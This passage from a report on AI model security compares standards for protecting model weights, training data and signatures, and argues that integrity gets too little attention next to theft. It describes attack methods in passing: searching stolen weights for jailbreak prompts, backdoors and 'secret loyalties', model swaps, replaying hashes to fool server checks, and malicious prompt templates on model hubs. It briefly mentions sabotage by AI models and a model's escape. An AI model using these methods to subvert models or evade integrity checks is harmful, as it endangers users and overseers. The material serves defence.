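This list is far more detailed than anything in SP 800-218A, but nearly all of it concerns secrecy. The six objectives for protecting unreleased weights cover copies and access but not alteration, and the appendix does not mention hashes or signatures for weights. Tight access control would still hinder tampering as well as copying, and the required background checks extend to staff with write access. The 256-bit encryption requirement does not ensure protection against tampering, because a malleable mode such as CTR would satisfy it.

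Training data is the only artifact that signatories are explicitly required to check for signs of tampering. The Commission lists this requirement under insider threats, which here include sabotage by AI models.

Two exceptions also reflect the focus on theft. The commitment does not apply to a model that is less capable than some model that anyone can download, and it ends for any model once the company publishes the weights or securely deletes them. Both exceptions are reasonable if theft is the only concern, because a thief would gain little from stealing a model inferior to a free one. They make less sense for tampering. If a bank relies on an older closed model, a backdoor in it could harm the bank's customers however good the free alternatives are. And once a company publishes its weights, the code no longer requires it to protect them, although they will now reach many more users.

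The Commission's rules on model evaluations are unusual in protecting the confidentiality of test data from the model's own developer. Outside evaluators often test a model on the developer's systems, where the developer could record the questions. Signatories must not store or analyse the inputs and outputs of these tests without the evaluators' express permission. The stated reason is the integrity of the evaluation, meaning the trustworthiness of its results.

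### ETSI EN 304 223

ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), also called EN 304 223, is a European standard for organisations that build AI systems, run them or manage their data. It grew out of the UK government's voluntary *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025). ETSI adopted the standard on December 8, 2025 and gave national standards bodies until September 30, 2026 to adopt it and withdraw conflicting standards. This deadline does not bind AI companies. Estonia's standards body lists no related EU directive or regulation for its national edition, EVS's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), which suggests that following the standard does not automatically count as complying with the AI Act. A customer could still require the standard in a contract.

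ETSI uses "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations. Organisations shall protect sensitive data, "such as training or test data", against unauthorised access. Developers shall apply proportionate protections to training data or weights that "could be confidential". Training data from non-public sources shall be present only in training and development environments. As in SP 800-218A, the need for secrecy depends partly on whether the material is already public.

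ETSI puts its integrity requirements in other provisions. It requires developers to release hashes for any model components they make available to others. This is weaker than requiring signatures, which Booth and colleagues offer as an alternative.

ETSI requires developers to document how they obtained public training data, where it came from and how they used it. They should record at least the source, such as a web address, and the date and time of collection. ETSI reasons that people usually discover poisoned data after training, if at all. Suppose a report in June reveals that an attacker controlled a website for two days in March. A developer with good records can check whether it collected pages from the site on those days. Secrecy would not have helped, because the data was already public.

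Developers should also keep an audit log of changes to system prompts (the standing instructions that guide a deployed model) and other settings. They may show this log to customers who run or use the model, but a falsified log is useless, so ETSI treats the log much like an integrity-only asset.

### How the documents compare

For each artifact, the table shows which properties each document protects with rules specific to that artifact. "Not separated" means general rules cover both properties together. A dash means there is no specific rule. The Cyber AI Profile column reflects that draft's outcomes for assets, data security and configuration. NIST's control overlays have no column because NIST has so far made assumptions only about whole systems.

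| Artifact | SP 800-218A | Cyber AI Profile (draft) | EU code | ETSI EN 304 223 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed weights | Both | Not separated | Confidentiality, unless a better model is public | Confidentiality |
| Published weights | Integrity | Not separated | – | Integrity |
| Checkpoints | – | – | – | – |
| Reward models | Secure storage; integrity if acquired from others | – | – | – |
| Non-public training data | Both | Not separated | Integrity | Both |
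| Public training data | Integrity | Not separated | Integrity | Integrity |
| Training logs | – | – | – | – |
| Private test data | Both | Not separated | Confidentiality, for outside evaluators' tests | Confidentiality |
| Published benchmarks | Integrity | Not separated | – | – |
| Configuration settings | Both if the model is closed, otherwise integrity | Integrity | – | Integrity |

ETSI also requires organisations to track, authenticate, secure and version-control all their assets. This gives closed weights and test data some integrity protection that the table does not show.

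All four documents call for guarding training data against tampering and, at least in some cases, for keeping closed weights secret. The protection of training data stands out in the EU code, which has few other integrity measures. The documents disagree most clearly about published weights. Booth and colleagues and ETSI require integrity but not secrecy for these weights, whereas the Commission drops all its security measures.

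Training logs are the largest omission. Booth and colleagues recommend archiving documentation of the entire training process, including how the developer prepared the data, but they do not discuss training-run logs or who may read them. ETSI requires an audit trail for models and datasets but does not address training logs either. Megas and colleagues discuss logs, but mainly those of systems in operation. NIST may eventually address part of this omission. According to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*, the agency plans to examine how logging should change for AI and may add guidance on provenance, forensic evidence and events in a model's life cycle.

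The documents leave a smaller gap around checkpoints. Checkpoints contain weights, so phrases such as "all model weights" and "unreleased model parameters" presumably cover them, but no document addresses the optimiser state stored with the weights. Only SP 800-218A mentions reward models, and none of the documents sets specific rules for other graders, such as scripts that check the code a model writes.

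Several documents contain ratings that resemble impact levels but measure something else. Booth and colleagues rate each task's priority relative to other tasks as high, medium or low. PS.1.3 has high priority for both closed and published weights. Megas and colleagues give each security outcome a priority from 1 to 3. For organisations securing their AI systems, protecting stored data has priority 1 and protecting data in transit has priority 3, so the priority for the same file would change when somebody sent it across a network. The Commission lets companies phase in security measures as a model's capabilities grow. This approach is closer to a rating of harm, but it applies to a model as a whole and has no separate scale for integrity. A developer that wants a FIPS 199 rating for its reward model or training log has to work one out itself.

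## How should closed model weights be classed?

Closed weights should be classed as needing both confidentiality and integrity protection, because reading them and altering them can each do severe harm. Developers and standards writers have worked out in detail how to prevent theft, but have given much less attention to tampering.

### Harm from disclosure

After a theft, the example developer can still sell access to its closed model, but it no longer has the model to itself. RAND (2024) describes weights as the combined product of computing power, data and algorithmic improvements, and cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief avoids these costs and needs only chips to run the model and knowledge of its architecture (how its parts fit together), which the structure of the weights may reveal. RAND put the cost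 of running such a model at less than half a cent per thousand tokens, so $1,000 buys at least 200 million tokens, or about 150 million words.

The thief also escapes the developer's safeguards. A developer that serves a model from its own machines can block dangerous requests, watch for suspicious accounts and ban them. It can't do any of this with a copy on someone else's computer, and the thief can train that copy further until it stops refusing requests. The danger depends on what the model can do. A stolen model that only sorts customer complaints poses little danger, but one that can find and exploit software flaws could be used to do great damage.

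A stolen copy also makes the original easier to attack. An outsider normally has to send prompts to the developer's servers, where the developer can see every attempt. Someone with the weights can calculate how each small change to a prompt affects the answer, and use the results to search privately for prompts that defeat the model's safety training. The attacker can then try those prompts on the real service. The attacker can also modify the copy to create a backdoored version that otherwise behaves like the original.

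A developer cannot recall weights once outsiders have copies. RAND counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked. It cites press reports from March 2023 about a Meta model and from January 2024 about a Mistral model.

A more recent theft happened at Fireworks AI, a US company that runs AI models for more than 10,000 customers. On October 6, 2026, it discovered that an intruder was using its internal credentials. The company first said there was no sign of unauthorised access to customers' models or datasets, according to the Taiwanese news report *警惕AI資安風險* (林, 2026). On October 23, criminals attacked a cloud provider that hosted Fireworks' development machines, and the next day an intruder went through the provider to run an unauthorised program on those machines, according to *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing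 info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026). In November, Fireworks confirmed that intruders had accessed some customers' datasets and incomplete model weights. Incomplete weights normally cannot run as the full model, so those customers may have lost less than if the intruders had accessed complete weights.

The loss of confidentiality at Fireworks also led to a loss of integrity for its customer Cursor, a maker of coding tools. According to the Russian business publication Инк, an attacker obtained an access key that Cursor had given to Fireworks, then used credentials from the exposed information to publish a malicious software extension. Cursor detected and blocked the last of this activity on November 1.

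### Harm from alteration

Banerjee and Aarne divide attacks on a model's integrity into sabotage and subversion. Sabotage makes the model less capable or less efficient. An attacker could set many of the weights to zero or add random noise to them, but both methods are easy to detect. Anyone who inspects the file can see the zeros, and noise raises the model's loss well above the value the developer recorded during training.

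Subversion makes the model serve the attacker. The mildest form is a general political bias, which evaluators can find by asking enough questions about sensitive topics. A backdoor is harder to find because it stays dormant until its trigger appears. Banerjee and Aarne worry most about "secret loyalties", where a model works towards the attacker's goals on its own initiative, in many situations and without a trigger. When they wrote, they did not think models were capable of this, but expected that models might be soon.

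They consider poisoned training data the most likely route to both kinds of attack, and give direct changes to finished weights a lower priority because developers can detect them fairly easily. Crude changes such as zeros and noise are easy to detect, but a model swap is harder. In a swap, the attacker trains a poisoned version separately and puts it in place of the real one. Banerjee and Aarne single this attack out as a concern. A careful attacker could give the replacement almost the same loss and test scores as the original, so the developer would have to compare the files directly.

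### A FIPS 199 rating

A reasonable rating for the example developer's closed weights is:

SC closed weights = {(confidentiality, HIGH), (integrity, HIGH), (availability, MODERATE)}

**Confidentiality** is rated high because the closed model is the developer's strongest, theft is irreversible, and its misuse could harm strangers. The developer could reasonably lower the rating to moderate or low once anyone can download a better model. RAND similarly leaves out models whose weights are not critical to secure.

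**Integrity** is high because restoring the correct file does not undo what the altered model has already done. Banerjee and Aarne illustrate this with a fictional 2028 attack in which a backdoored coding model inserts subtle flaws into American software for nine months before anyone notices. The developer could replace the weights in an afternoon, but its customers could no longer tell which of their code was safe. The earlier observation that organisations recover more fully from alteration than from disclosure therefore applies to the weights file, but not to everything people produced with the model.

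This high rating is based more on possible harm than on past cases. In Banerjee and Aarne's main real example, a researcher got a backdoor into DeepSeek's R1 model by planting text in public code repositories, which is an attack on training data. But FIPS 199 bases ratings on how bad a loss would be, not how likely it is, so a shortage of past attacks is no reason to lower the rating. A better reason is that few people rely on the model, so an experimental model that only a few engineers use might rate moderate. The integrity rating should stay high for an older model that customers still depend on, even after its confidentiality rating has fallen.

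**Availability** is moderate because an outage would stop customers' work and cost the developer revenue, but the developer could reload the weights from another copy. If a hospital or a power company could not operate safely without the model, the rating should be high.

### RAND's five security levels

A high rating means that weights need strong protection, but it doesn't specify which attackers the protection has to stop. RAND's 2024 report addresses this question for theft. RAND interviewed more than 30 experts from AI companies, government and the security industry, and listed 38 ways to steal weights, from guessing passwords to bribing staff and armed break-ins. It then had experts score how feasible each method was for five classes of attacker, on a scale from 1 to 5.

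The scores helped to determine the level at which each defence is first required. For example, the experts might give an attack a score of 1 for criminal gangs and 3 for leading intelligence agencies. A company worried only about gangs could do without the matching defence, which would first be required at the fourth level. Each level also includes everything required at the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it is likely to stop | Examples of what it adds |
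|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | Encryption where practical, access control, a log of access |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making moderate or untargeted efforts | Weights kept only on servers, monitoring of copies on the network |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies, terrorist groups and disgruntled employees | Software interfaces that make weights hard to copy, approval by several people for sensitive access, two independent layers of security |
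| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state-backed groups | Isolated storage, trusted execution environments, four independent layers |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, supervision of everyone who enters, eight independent layers |

RAND claims less for SL5 than for the other levels, saying only that such a system "could plausibly be claimed" to stop these operations. RAND also judged SL5 impossible to achieve in 2024 and expected that companies would need help from the national security community.

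The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the top levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. Some also insisted that at most a few dozen people should be able to access the weights, while others called such a cut unnecessary or unworkable. The levels therefore summarise expert judgement and are not a tested guarantee. RAND offers them as benchmarks for security teams to adapt, not as a pass-or-fail standard for companies.

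RAND's security levels cover only theft, copying and imitation of weights. RAND acknowledges that integrity matters but puts it outside the report's scope. It also leaves out attacks such as data poisoning because they seldom help an attacker steal weights. A company could therefore meet the SL4 benchmark without anyone assessing whether it could stop or detect a model swap.

### The SL5 Standard

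The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit founded in March 2025, is trying to turn RAND's highest security level, SL5, into detailed requirements. Its preliminary draft, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, March 2026), is an overlay on SP 800-53, the catalogue of controls that NIST is also adapting for AI. The group wants AI companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, so the draft focuses on measures that take years to prepare, such as special buildings and chips.

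They have in mind a state attacker with resources comparable to 1,000 people working for years on a budget of up to $1 billion. They consider the main user to be a company close to automating AI research, whose models could be worth more for internal research than for sale to customers.

The design's outer zone, the SL5 Network, has no connection to the internet or any other outside network. Researchers use it for their daily work, and AI models may run experiments there in confined environments. The inner zone consists of *weight enclaves*, which hold the most sensitive weights and the systems that need direct access to them, such as those for training and running the model. Each enclave must fit within a single facility and may not have a direct network link to another enclave.

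Several rules govern what can happen in an enclave:

- **Signed code only.** Staff must test and sign every program before it enters, and nobody may write and run code interactively. The AI chips themselves check the signatures, so that an attacker who controls the host computer cannot simply load another program.
- **Two-person authorisation.** Two authorised people must approve critical operations on weights or on the keys that protect them. At least one must hold the highest of five levels of staff vetting.
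- **Supervised entry.** At least two people with that level of vetting must be present in the secure areas at all times, and they must escort anyone without it.
- **Encryption between chips.** Data stays encrypted as it travels from one chip to another, with checks that detect changes on the way.

Thiergart and colleagues aim to protect confidentiality, integrity and availability, so their scope is wider than RAND's. Several of their rules would hinder tampering. An insider could not run an unapproved program to edit the weights, and would need a second person's agreement for any critical operation. But the code-signing rules apply to software and firmware, not weights, so an approved program could still load a swapped weight file unless the developer also makes it check the weights.

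The draft also leaves companies some choice about how far to guard against tampering. How much of the US government's building standard for secret facilities applies depends on whether a company is mainly concerned with theft of weights and keys, or also with sabotage and theft of algorithmic insights. Thiergart and colleagues also list several unsolved problems, including whether private companies can vet staff well enough without government help.

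### What developers say they have achieved

Anthropic, a leading AI developer, introduced a set of protections called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the security part is meant to protect weights "from being illicitly obtained".

In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) released the third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. According to the blogger thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the ASL-3 protections continue to apply across Anthropic's models, and security must now cover insider threats. Anthropic also recommends that the whole industry guard against insiders up to and including the chief executive, and names RAND's SL4, but this does not mean that Anthropic has reached SL4 itself. GovAI's *Anthropic's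 RSP v3.0* explains that the company argues some of its earlier commitments make sense only if competitors match them, because it might otherwise fall behind.

On November 30, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. According to Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks*, the company has set up restricted computing environments to make its most sensitive weights harder to steal, fixed more than 18,000 internal security issues, and replaced some outside software with its own. The last two measures should also make tampering harder, though Anthropic's stated concern for the weights is theft.

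Outsiders can check little of this. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post, points out that Anthropic's own documents are the only source for both the original training date and the delay. The post gives some weight to the company's October 26 share prospectus, which mentioned a delay to strengthen protection against weight theft, because a false statement there would carry legal risk.

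Other developers' published commitments are generally less complete. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria taken from established risk management. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. The scores cover risk management as a whole, so a low score does not prove that a company guards its weights badly. Stelling and colleagues also warn that written commitments may not match practice. They found many phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate", which make it hard to tell whether a company has kept its word. They call weight security "containment measures", and their definition covers controls that prevent a model's theft or escape but not controls against tampering.

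### Is integrity neglected?

These documents largely support Banerjee and Aarne's complaint that integrity gets too little attention. Banerjee and Aarne accept that companies have a reason to prevent tampering, since a backdoor would damage their reputation. But many of the necessary measures slow engineers down, and they doubt that market incentives alone will lead to funding for the research needed to make these measures practical. They want NIST to write voluntary guidance and the US government to organise exercises in which friendly attackers try to poison leading models.

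A developer that aims for SL3 can tell customers that it expects to stop criminal gangs and disgruntled employees from stealing its weights. Without levels for integrity, it has no comparable way to say which attackers it could stop from altering them. The SL5 draft only partly meets this need, because it covers a single level and does not yet include most of the controls that level will require.

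RAND's *Securing the AI Lifecycle*, a guide to controls for each stage of an AI system's life, warns of harm if weights are "stolen or altered", but its deployment chapter concentrates on theft. The chapter lists six controls for weights. Four rely on encryption or other cryptography, and the other two restrict access and keep weights off local devices. Model theft is listed among the threats that each control addresses, while poisoning and model swaps are not listed for any of them. For one control, the chapter recommends encryption to ensure both confidentiality and integrity, although encryption in a malleable mode does not ensure integrity.

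A defender of the present approach could reasonably reply that secrecy and integrity do not need separate levels because the same controls protect both. An intruder who cannot reach the weights can neither copy nor change them, and RAND's SL3 already calls for approval by several people, restricted interfaces and a programme against insider threats. SL3 also includes frequent integrity checks, but these compare a system's configuration with an approved baseline and do not necessarily cover the weights.

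The reply fails for other controls, as the table shows.

| Control | Effect on copying | Effect on alteration |
|---|---|---|
| Encryption of the stored file | Stops anyone without the key | Little in a malleable mode, and none against an insider who can use the key |
| Limits on who may read the file | Reduce the number of possible thieves | None unless they also limit who may write to it |
| Approval by two people | Stops a lone insider | Stops a lone insider, if every change needs approval |
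| Hash or signature | None | Reveals changes made after the developer computed it |
| Limit on outgoing data | Slows or prevents theft | None |

Encryption fails against an authorised insider even when it includes an authentication check. Suppose an engineer has permission to run programs that use the weights *W* and the encryption key *K*. The engineer's program decrypts the file, changes it to *W*′ and encrypts the result with the same key:

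Dec(*K*, Enc(*K*, *W*′)) = *W*′

The new file decrypts without an error because the program computed a valid check value for it. The check shows only that somebody with access to *K* produced the file. To catch the engineer, the developer needs a second person's approval for changes, or a hash of the original that the engineer cannot replace. The hash does not help if the engineer only copies *W*.

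Secrecy and integrity can also conflict. Weights are easier to keep secret when very few people have access to them, but finding a backdoor may require outside experts to examine the weights directly because, as Banerjee and Aarne argue, tests that only send prompts are unlikely to reveal one. A developer with a single "weight security" target could improve its score by denying these experts access.

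The complaint is therefore justified, but developers could address it without running two entirely separate security programmes. They could keep RAND's five classes of attacker and the shared controls, and add requirements at each level for preventing and detecting changes.

### Checking the weights that customers use

The most direct of those additions is a hash check on the model in service. Banerjee and Aarne recommend that developers periodically compare served models with reference hashes. In outline, such a check could work as follows:

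1. The developer finishes testing the model, and several people approve it for release. A log records who approved it, what tests it passed and how it should behave.
2. A program computes the reference hash from the approved file. The developer signs the hash and keeps it away from the servers that run the model.
3. Each server computes the hash of its weights before loading them, and refuses to start if the result differs from the reference.
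4. The developer repeats the check while the model is running, in case someone has changed the weights in memory.

A large model usually runs on many chips, each holding part of the weights, so the developer needs a reference hash for each part. Hashing the example developer's terabyte would take a little over eight minutes on one processor core at 2 gigabytes per second, or ten seconds on 50 such cores in parallel.

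The fourth step is the hardest, because an attacker who controls a server also controls what it reports. If the developer always asks for the same hash, H(*W*), the attacker can save the 32-byte answer, load the altered weights *W*′ and send back the saved value each time. The developer can prevent this by sending a new random number *r* with each request and asking for

H(*r* ‖ *W*)

where ‖ means that the program joins the number and the weights together before hashing them. The attacker cannot prepare the answer without knowing *r* in advance. The developer can calculate a supply of numbers and answers beforehand, so the computer that does the checking does not need its own copy of the weights.

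The attacker could still pass this check by keeping the real weights on a disk to answer the requests while the chips serve *W*′ to customers. Banerjee and Aarne therefore suggest running the check through a hardware-enforced channel. The SL5 draft includes a related feature called remote attestation, in which a chip uses a built-in key to prove its identity and which firmware it started with. A developer could extend this so that the chip also reports a hash of the weights in its memory. An attacker who controlled only the host computer could not forge that report.

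Banerjee and Aarne note that an attacker could change a model's behaviour without changing its weights by replacing the system prompt, for example with one that contains the trigger for an existing backdoor. The developer should therefore hash the system prompt and other settings as well as the weights. Approval rules also need to apply to senior managers, who can often override security controls and explain unusual access as a business need.

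During training, every step changes the weights, so there is no fixed reference to check them against. The developer could save and hash the weights after each step, but for a one-terabyte model and 100,000 steps that would take 100,000 terabytes of storage, not counting the optimiser state. Banerjee and Aarne suggest making training runs exactly repeatable instead, so that an auditor could rerun part of one and compare the results. Repeating a run does not normally produce identical weights, and Banerjee and Aarne call for more research on how to make it do so.

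## What protection do published weights still need?

Published weights still need integrity protection but no longer need secrecy, which the developer permanently gave up by releasing the file. They resemble a public key (a PSP) because anyone may read them, but an altered or swapped file can harm everyone who downloads it.

The developer still has to protect the link between its name and the exact files it released. Users can't detect tampering by looking at the files, because a model is "an uninspectable collection of weights" (Google, 2025), sometimes with program code attached. Users often retrain or compress their own copies, but this misleads nobody unless they present the result as the original.

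On the FIPS 199 scale, the example developer might rate its published weights like this:

SC published weights = {(confidentiality, NA), (integrity, HIGH), (availability, LOW)}

Published weights need a high level of integrity protection, assuming many businesses use the model, because one altered file on the download page would reach every new user. A moderate level might be enough if only hobbyists used it. The weights need only a low level of availability protection because existing users already have copies and can share them.

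### How model signing works

In June 2025 the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, published a standard format for signing models. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, explain that a single signature covers a list of all the files in a release, called a manifest. Suppose the example developer's 16-gigabyte model comes in four files of 4 gigabytes each, *W*₁ to *W*₄. In outline, signing and checking it takes five steps:

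1. The developer computes the SHA-256 hash of each file: *h*₁ = H(*W*₁), and so on up to *h*₄.
2. It lists the file names and hashes in a manifest, *M*. The four hashes take up 128 bytes.
3. It signs the manifest with its private key *S*, which gives the signature *σ* = Sign(*S*, *M*).
4. It publishes *M* and *σ* in a small file beside the weights, and tells users which public key *P* to expect.
5. Before loading the model, the user's program checks that Verify(*P*, *M*, *σ*) = valid. It then recomputes the four hashes, and loads the model only if they all match the manifest.

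Suppose an attacker changes one byte in the third file. Each weight takes up two bytes, so this affects one weight out of 8 billion. In bfloat16, a common two-byte number format, flipping one bit could change a weight of 0.5 to 0.5039, which nobody would notice, or to about 1.7 × 10³⁸, which would probably make the model produce nonsense. The check detects either change and identifies the altered file.

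An attacker who controls the download page can try several other things:

| What the attacker does | Result of the user's check |
|---|---|
| Changes a byte in *W*₃ | The hash of *W*₃ does not match the manifest |
| Also puts the new hash in the manifest | The signature is invalid for the new manifest |
| Also signs the new manifest with another key | The signature is invalid under *P* |
| Deletes the signature | Fails only if the program refuses unsigned models |
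| Adds a malicious file | Fails only if the program rejects files missing from the manifest |
| Offers an older release with its genuine signature | Passes, unless the program also checks the version |

*Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from an industry group called the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), argues that signing completely removes the risk of a model-sharing site altering a model. The last three rows show that this depends on how strict the user's program is. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (Kliukovkin, 2026) recommends that the program refuse to start after any error, including a missing signature, because an attacker who controls the storage can easily delete the signature. The user should also specify the expected model and, if possible, its version. Otherwise an attacker could bring back an old release with a known flaw.

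The check adds very little time if the program computes the hashes during the download. For a 14-gigabyte model, Kliukovkin found that this increased download time by 0.05%, compared with 7% when a separate program read the files again afterwards. For 140 gigabytes, the second reading added 53% because the files no longer fitted in memory and had to be read from disk. Users who keep downloaded files for a long time should still repeat the check just before loading them, in case somebody has altered them.

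Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* describes an alternative to long-lived private keys, which thieves can steal. The signer proves its identity through an existing login system, and a certificate authority issues a certificate that lasts just long enough to sign one model. Users check for an expected identity, such as the developer's release system, instead of an expected key. A public log records every signature, and the user's program confirms that the log contains the model's signature, as Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* explains. The developer can use the log to catch an insider who signs a model without permission, but only by monitoring it for unexpected entries, as PyPI's *A tool for signing and verifying ML models* advises.

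### The files that come with the weights

A release contains more than weights, and an attacker can change how a model behaves without touching them.

The **tokenizer** converts text into the numbers the model processes and converts the model's output back into text. If an attacker swapped the entries for "allow" and "deny", users would see "allow" whenever the model produced the number for "deny".

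The **configuration** describes the model's structure, such as its number of layers, and can also specify a program for the user's software to run. On November 24, 2026, the security company JFrog found an account exploiting this on Hugging Face, the most popular site for sharing models. According to ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026), the configuration file pointed to a program that stole passwords and keys. The program ran before the user's software had read any weights, if the user had allowed code supplied with the model to run. One of the account's models had no weights. Hugging Face disabled all 13 repositories the same day, and JFrog found no sign of real victims.

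The **prompt template** arranges the user's messages and any standing instructions into the form the model expects. An attacker can hide extra instructions in it. Pillar Security's *From discovery to large scale validation* describes how an attacker could alter the template in a legitimate model file and re-upload the file. Pillar and researchers at Fujitsu tested such attacks on 18 models and four of the programs people use to run them.

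Criminals have used the method too. ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026) reports that the security firm malspark scanned all 3.27 million public model repositories on Hugging Face and found five malicious models, which together had 2,428 downloads. Two had a remote-control program for Windows computers attached to the end of the file, which the software that runs models does not read. On November 26 the attacker updated the template so that the model began every reply with a command that would unpack and start the program. People who had downloaded the models earlier had the hidden program but not the command.

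**Loading code** is the most direct route for an attacker, because it is an ordinary program that runs on the user's computer.

All four therefore belong in the manifest, along with the weights. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes an attack that works when the publisher signs some files, such as the weights, but not templates and other supporting files. Signing the whole release and checking it when the model runs prevents the attack, but publishers on open sites rarely do this because they treat templates and settings as freely editable. NVIDIA does sign the weights, configuration and tokenizer as a unit.

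### Substituted repositories and names

An attacker may not need to alter the developer's files if they can lead users to different ones. In April 2026, OpenAI released Privacy Filter, a model that finds and removes personal information in text (The Hacker News, *Fake OpenAI Privacy Filter Repo Hits #1 on Hugging Face*, 2026). On May 7, the security company HiddenLayer found a fake copy under the account name "Open-OSS" (HiddenLayer, *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"*, 2026).

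The attackers had copied OpenAI's description almost word for word and added an instruction to run a loading program. One function in that program, named as if it verified checksums, turned off a security check on internet connections and fetched a command that led to the installation of software for stealing passwords and cryptocurrency. The repository reached first place on the site's trending list, with about 244,000 downloads in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer thinks the attackers almost certainly inflated that number, since nearly all of the 667 accounts that "liked" the repository had names that looked machine-generated. Hugging Face has since removed the repository.

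A valid signature on OpenAI's real model would have helped against this attack only if users knew to require a signature from OpenAI before running anything.

A second kind of substitution exploits the names of deleted accounts. Software often fetches a model by its account name and model name. Hugging Face let anyone register an account name after its owner had deleted it. Researchers at Unit 42, part of the security company Palo Alto Networks, registered such names and uploaded their own models under the old model names. Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry, two services for running models, still listed the originals. When the researchers deployed those models, the services ran the replacements, which gave the researchers access to the host machines. The researchers also found thousands of open-source projects that referred to names an attacker could take over. After Unit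 42 reported the problem in February 2025, Google began scanning daily for models whose owners' accounts no longer existed.

Unit 42 recommends *pinning*, which means specifying a model's exact version as well as its name. A program with a pinned version would report an error instead of loading the replacement. A signature check would also catch the swap, since the new owner of the name would not have the original developer's private key. Pinning is simpler, but the user has to start from a genuine version and update the pin for every new release.

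### Compressed copies

Many people who run a model on their own computer use a *quantised* copy, which stores each weight less precisely to save space. The example developer's 16-gigabyte model would shrink to a little over 4 gigabytes at 4 bits per weight. Often someone other than the developer makes the copy. Its hash differs from the original's, so the developer's signature does not cover it. The person who made the copy can sign it, but *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) points out that a dishonest person could add a backdoor before signing, and the signature would still be valid.

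A user could check a quantised copy of a model by quantising the original again and comparing hashes. Liu and Tsai examined 198 of the most downloaded repositories of quantised models on Hugging Face to see whether they gave enough information for this. None did, because none fully recorded the software build used to make their copies.

The build matters because of rounding. A common method divides the weights into small blocks and stores each weight as a 4-bit code, *c*, with a scale, *s*, for the whole block, so that the original weight is roughly *s* × *c*. To choose the scale, the program does many calculations of the form *ab* + *d*. Some builds round once, at the end, while others round twice:

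round(*ab* + *d*) or round(round(*ab*) + *d*)

The tiny difference sometimes leads to another scale, and then the files no longer match. An honest copy can therefore fail the comparison.

Publishers could largely fix this. Liu and Tsai tried to recreate eight files from four repositories. They recreated one using only the published descriptions and materials, and seven on a standard PC processor when they also supplied the rounding setting and the exact format of each part of the model. In a separate test, a build that always rounds twice produced identical files on both types of computer, with no measurable loss of quality.

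### How many publishers sign their models?

NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalogue since March 2025, according to CoSAI. HiddenLayer reported that Google's Kaggle, another site for sharing models, was adopting the same signing format.

Hugging Face is much larger, but there appears to be no count of its signed models. Older evidence suggests there were few. *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (2024) found that the site supported signatures on individual changes to a repository but had no stated policy on signing. *Securing the AI Software Supply Chain* (Chaudhuri, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2024) noted that developers seldom used this option, probably because managing the keys took effort and signing slowed uploads. The short-lived certificates described earlier remove much of the effort of managing keys.

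Signing code changes in general software is only roughly comparable to signing a finished model, but it shows how often programmers sign their work. *Claimed or Attested?* (2026) covers 5.87 billion recorded code changes, of which 17.59% were signed. Only 0.02% of the signed changes used the family of methods that includes Sigstore. These figures suggest that programmers are slow to adopt signing when it is optional.

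Someone also has to check a signature for it to protect anyone. Kliukovkin found that publishers had begun to sign models, but that checking the signatures on download was still manual. His proposal to build the check into KServe, a widely used system for running models, was still under review in July 2026.

### What a signature cannot show

A valid signature does not show that the developer trained the model honestly or that the model behaves well. The owners of the malicious accounts that malspark found could have signed their models, and every signature check would have passed.

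CoSAI's answer is to sign more than the hash. It proposes that developers publish signed claims of three types, each tied to the identity of whoever makes it:

- **Integrity:** this release has this hash.
- **Provenance:** the developer made this release by running this process on these inputs.
- **Properties:** this release has a stated quality, such as a certain score on a benchmark.

Users decide whose provenance claims to trust, and can set rules such as refusing any model trained on a particular dataset. If someone later discovers that a dataset was poisoned, users can search the claims for models trained on it.

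CoSAI advises developers to make the first claim as soon as training ends and another at publication, because an insider could alter the weights in between.

The signature prevents anyone else from changing a claim, but the claim may still be false. CoSAI suggests that users who catch a developer in a false claim should trust that developer less. This gives developers a reason to be honest, but it does not protect users who have already relied on the model, and it does little to deter an attacker who can open a new account.

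Anyone with published weights and a public benchmark can check a reported score by rerunning the test. Outsiders can rarely check a provenance claim, because they would need the training data and enough computing power to repeat the training. Even an accurate score may not apply to the copy people use, since an attacker can design weights that behave well until somebody quantises them. Liu and Tsai acknowledge that recreating the quantised file would not reveal this attack, because the quantisation itself is done correctly.

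Other organisations can add their own signed claims about a model, so an independent evaluator could vouch for its test results. Users would then have to trust the evaluator's competence as well as its honesty. Most of this is still only planned. When CoSAI published its paper in September 2025, the OpenSSF signing tool supported integrity claims, but signed provenance was planned for future versions.

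## How should reward models and other graders be classed?

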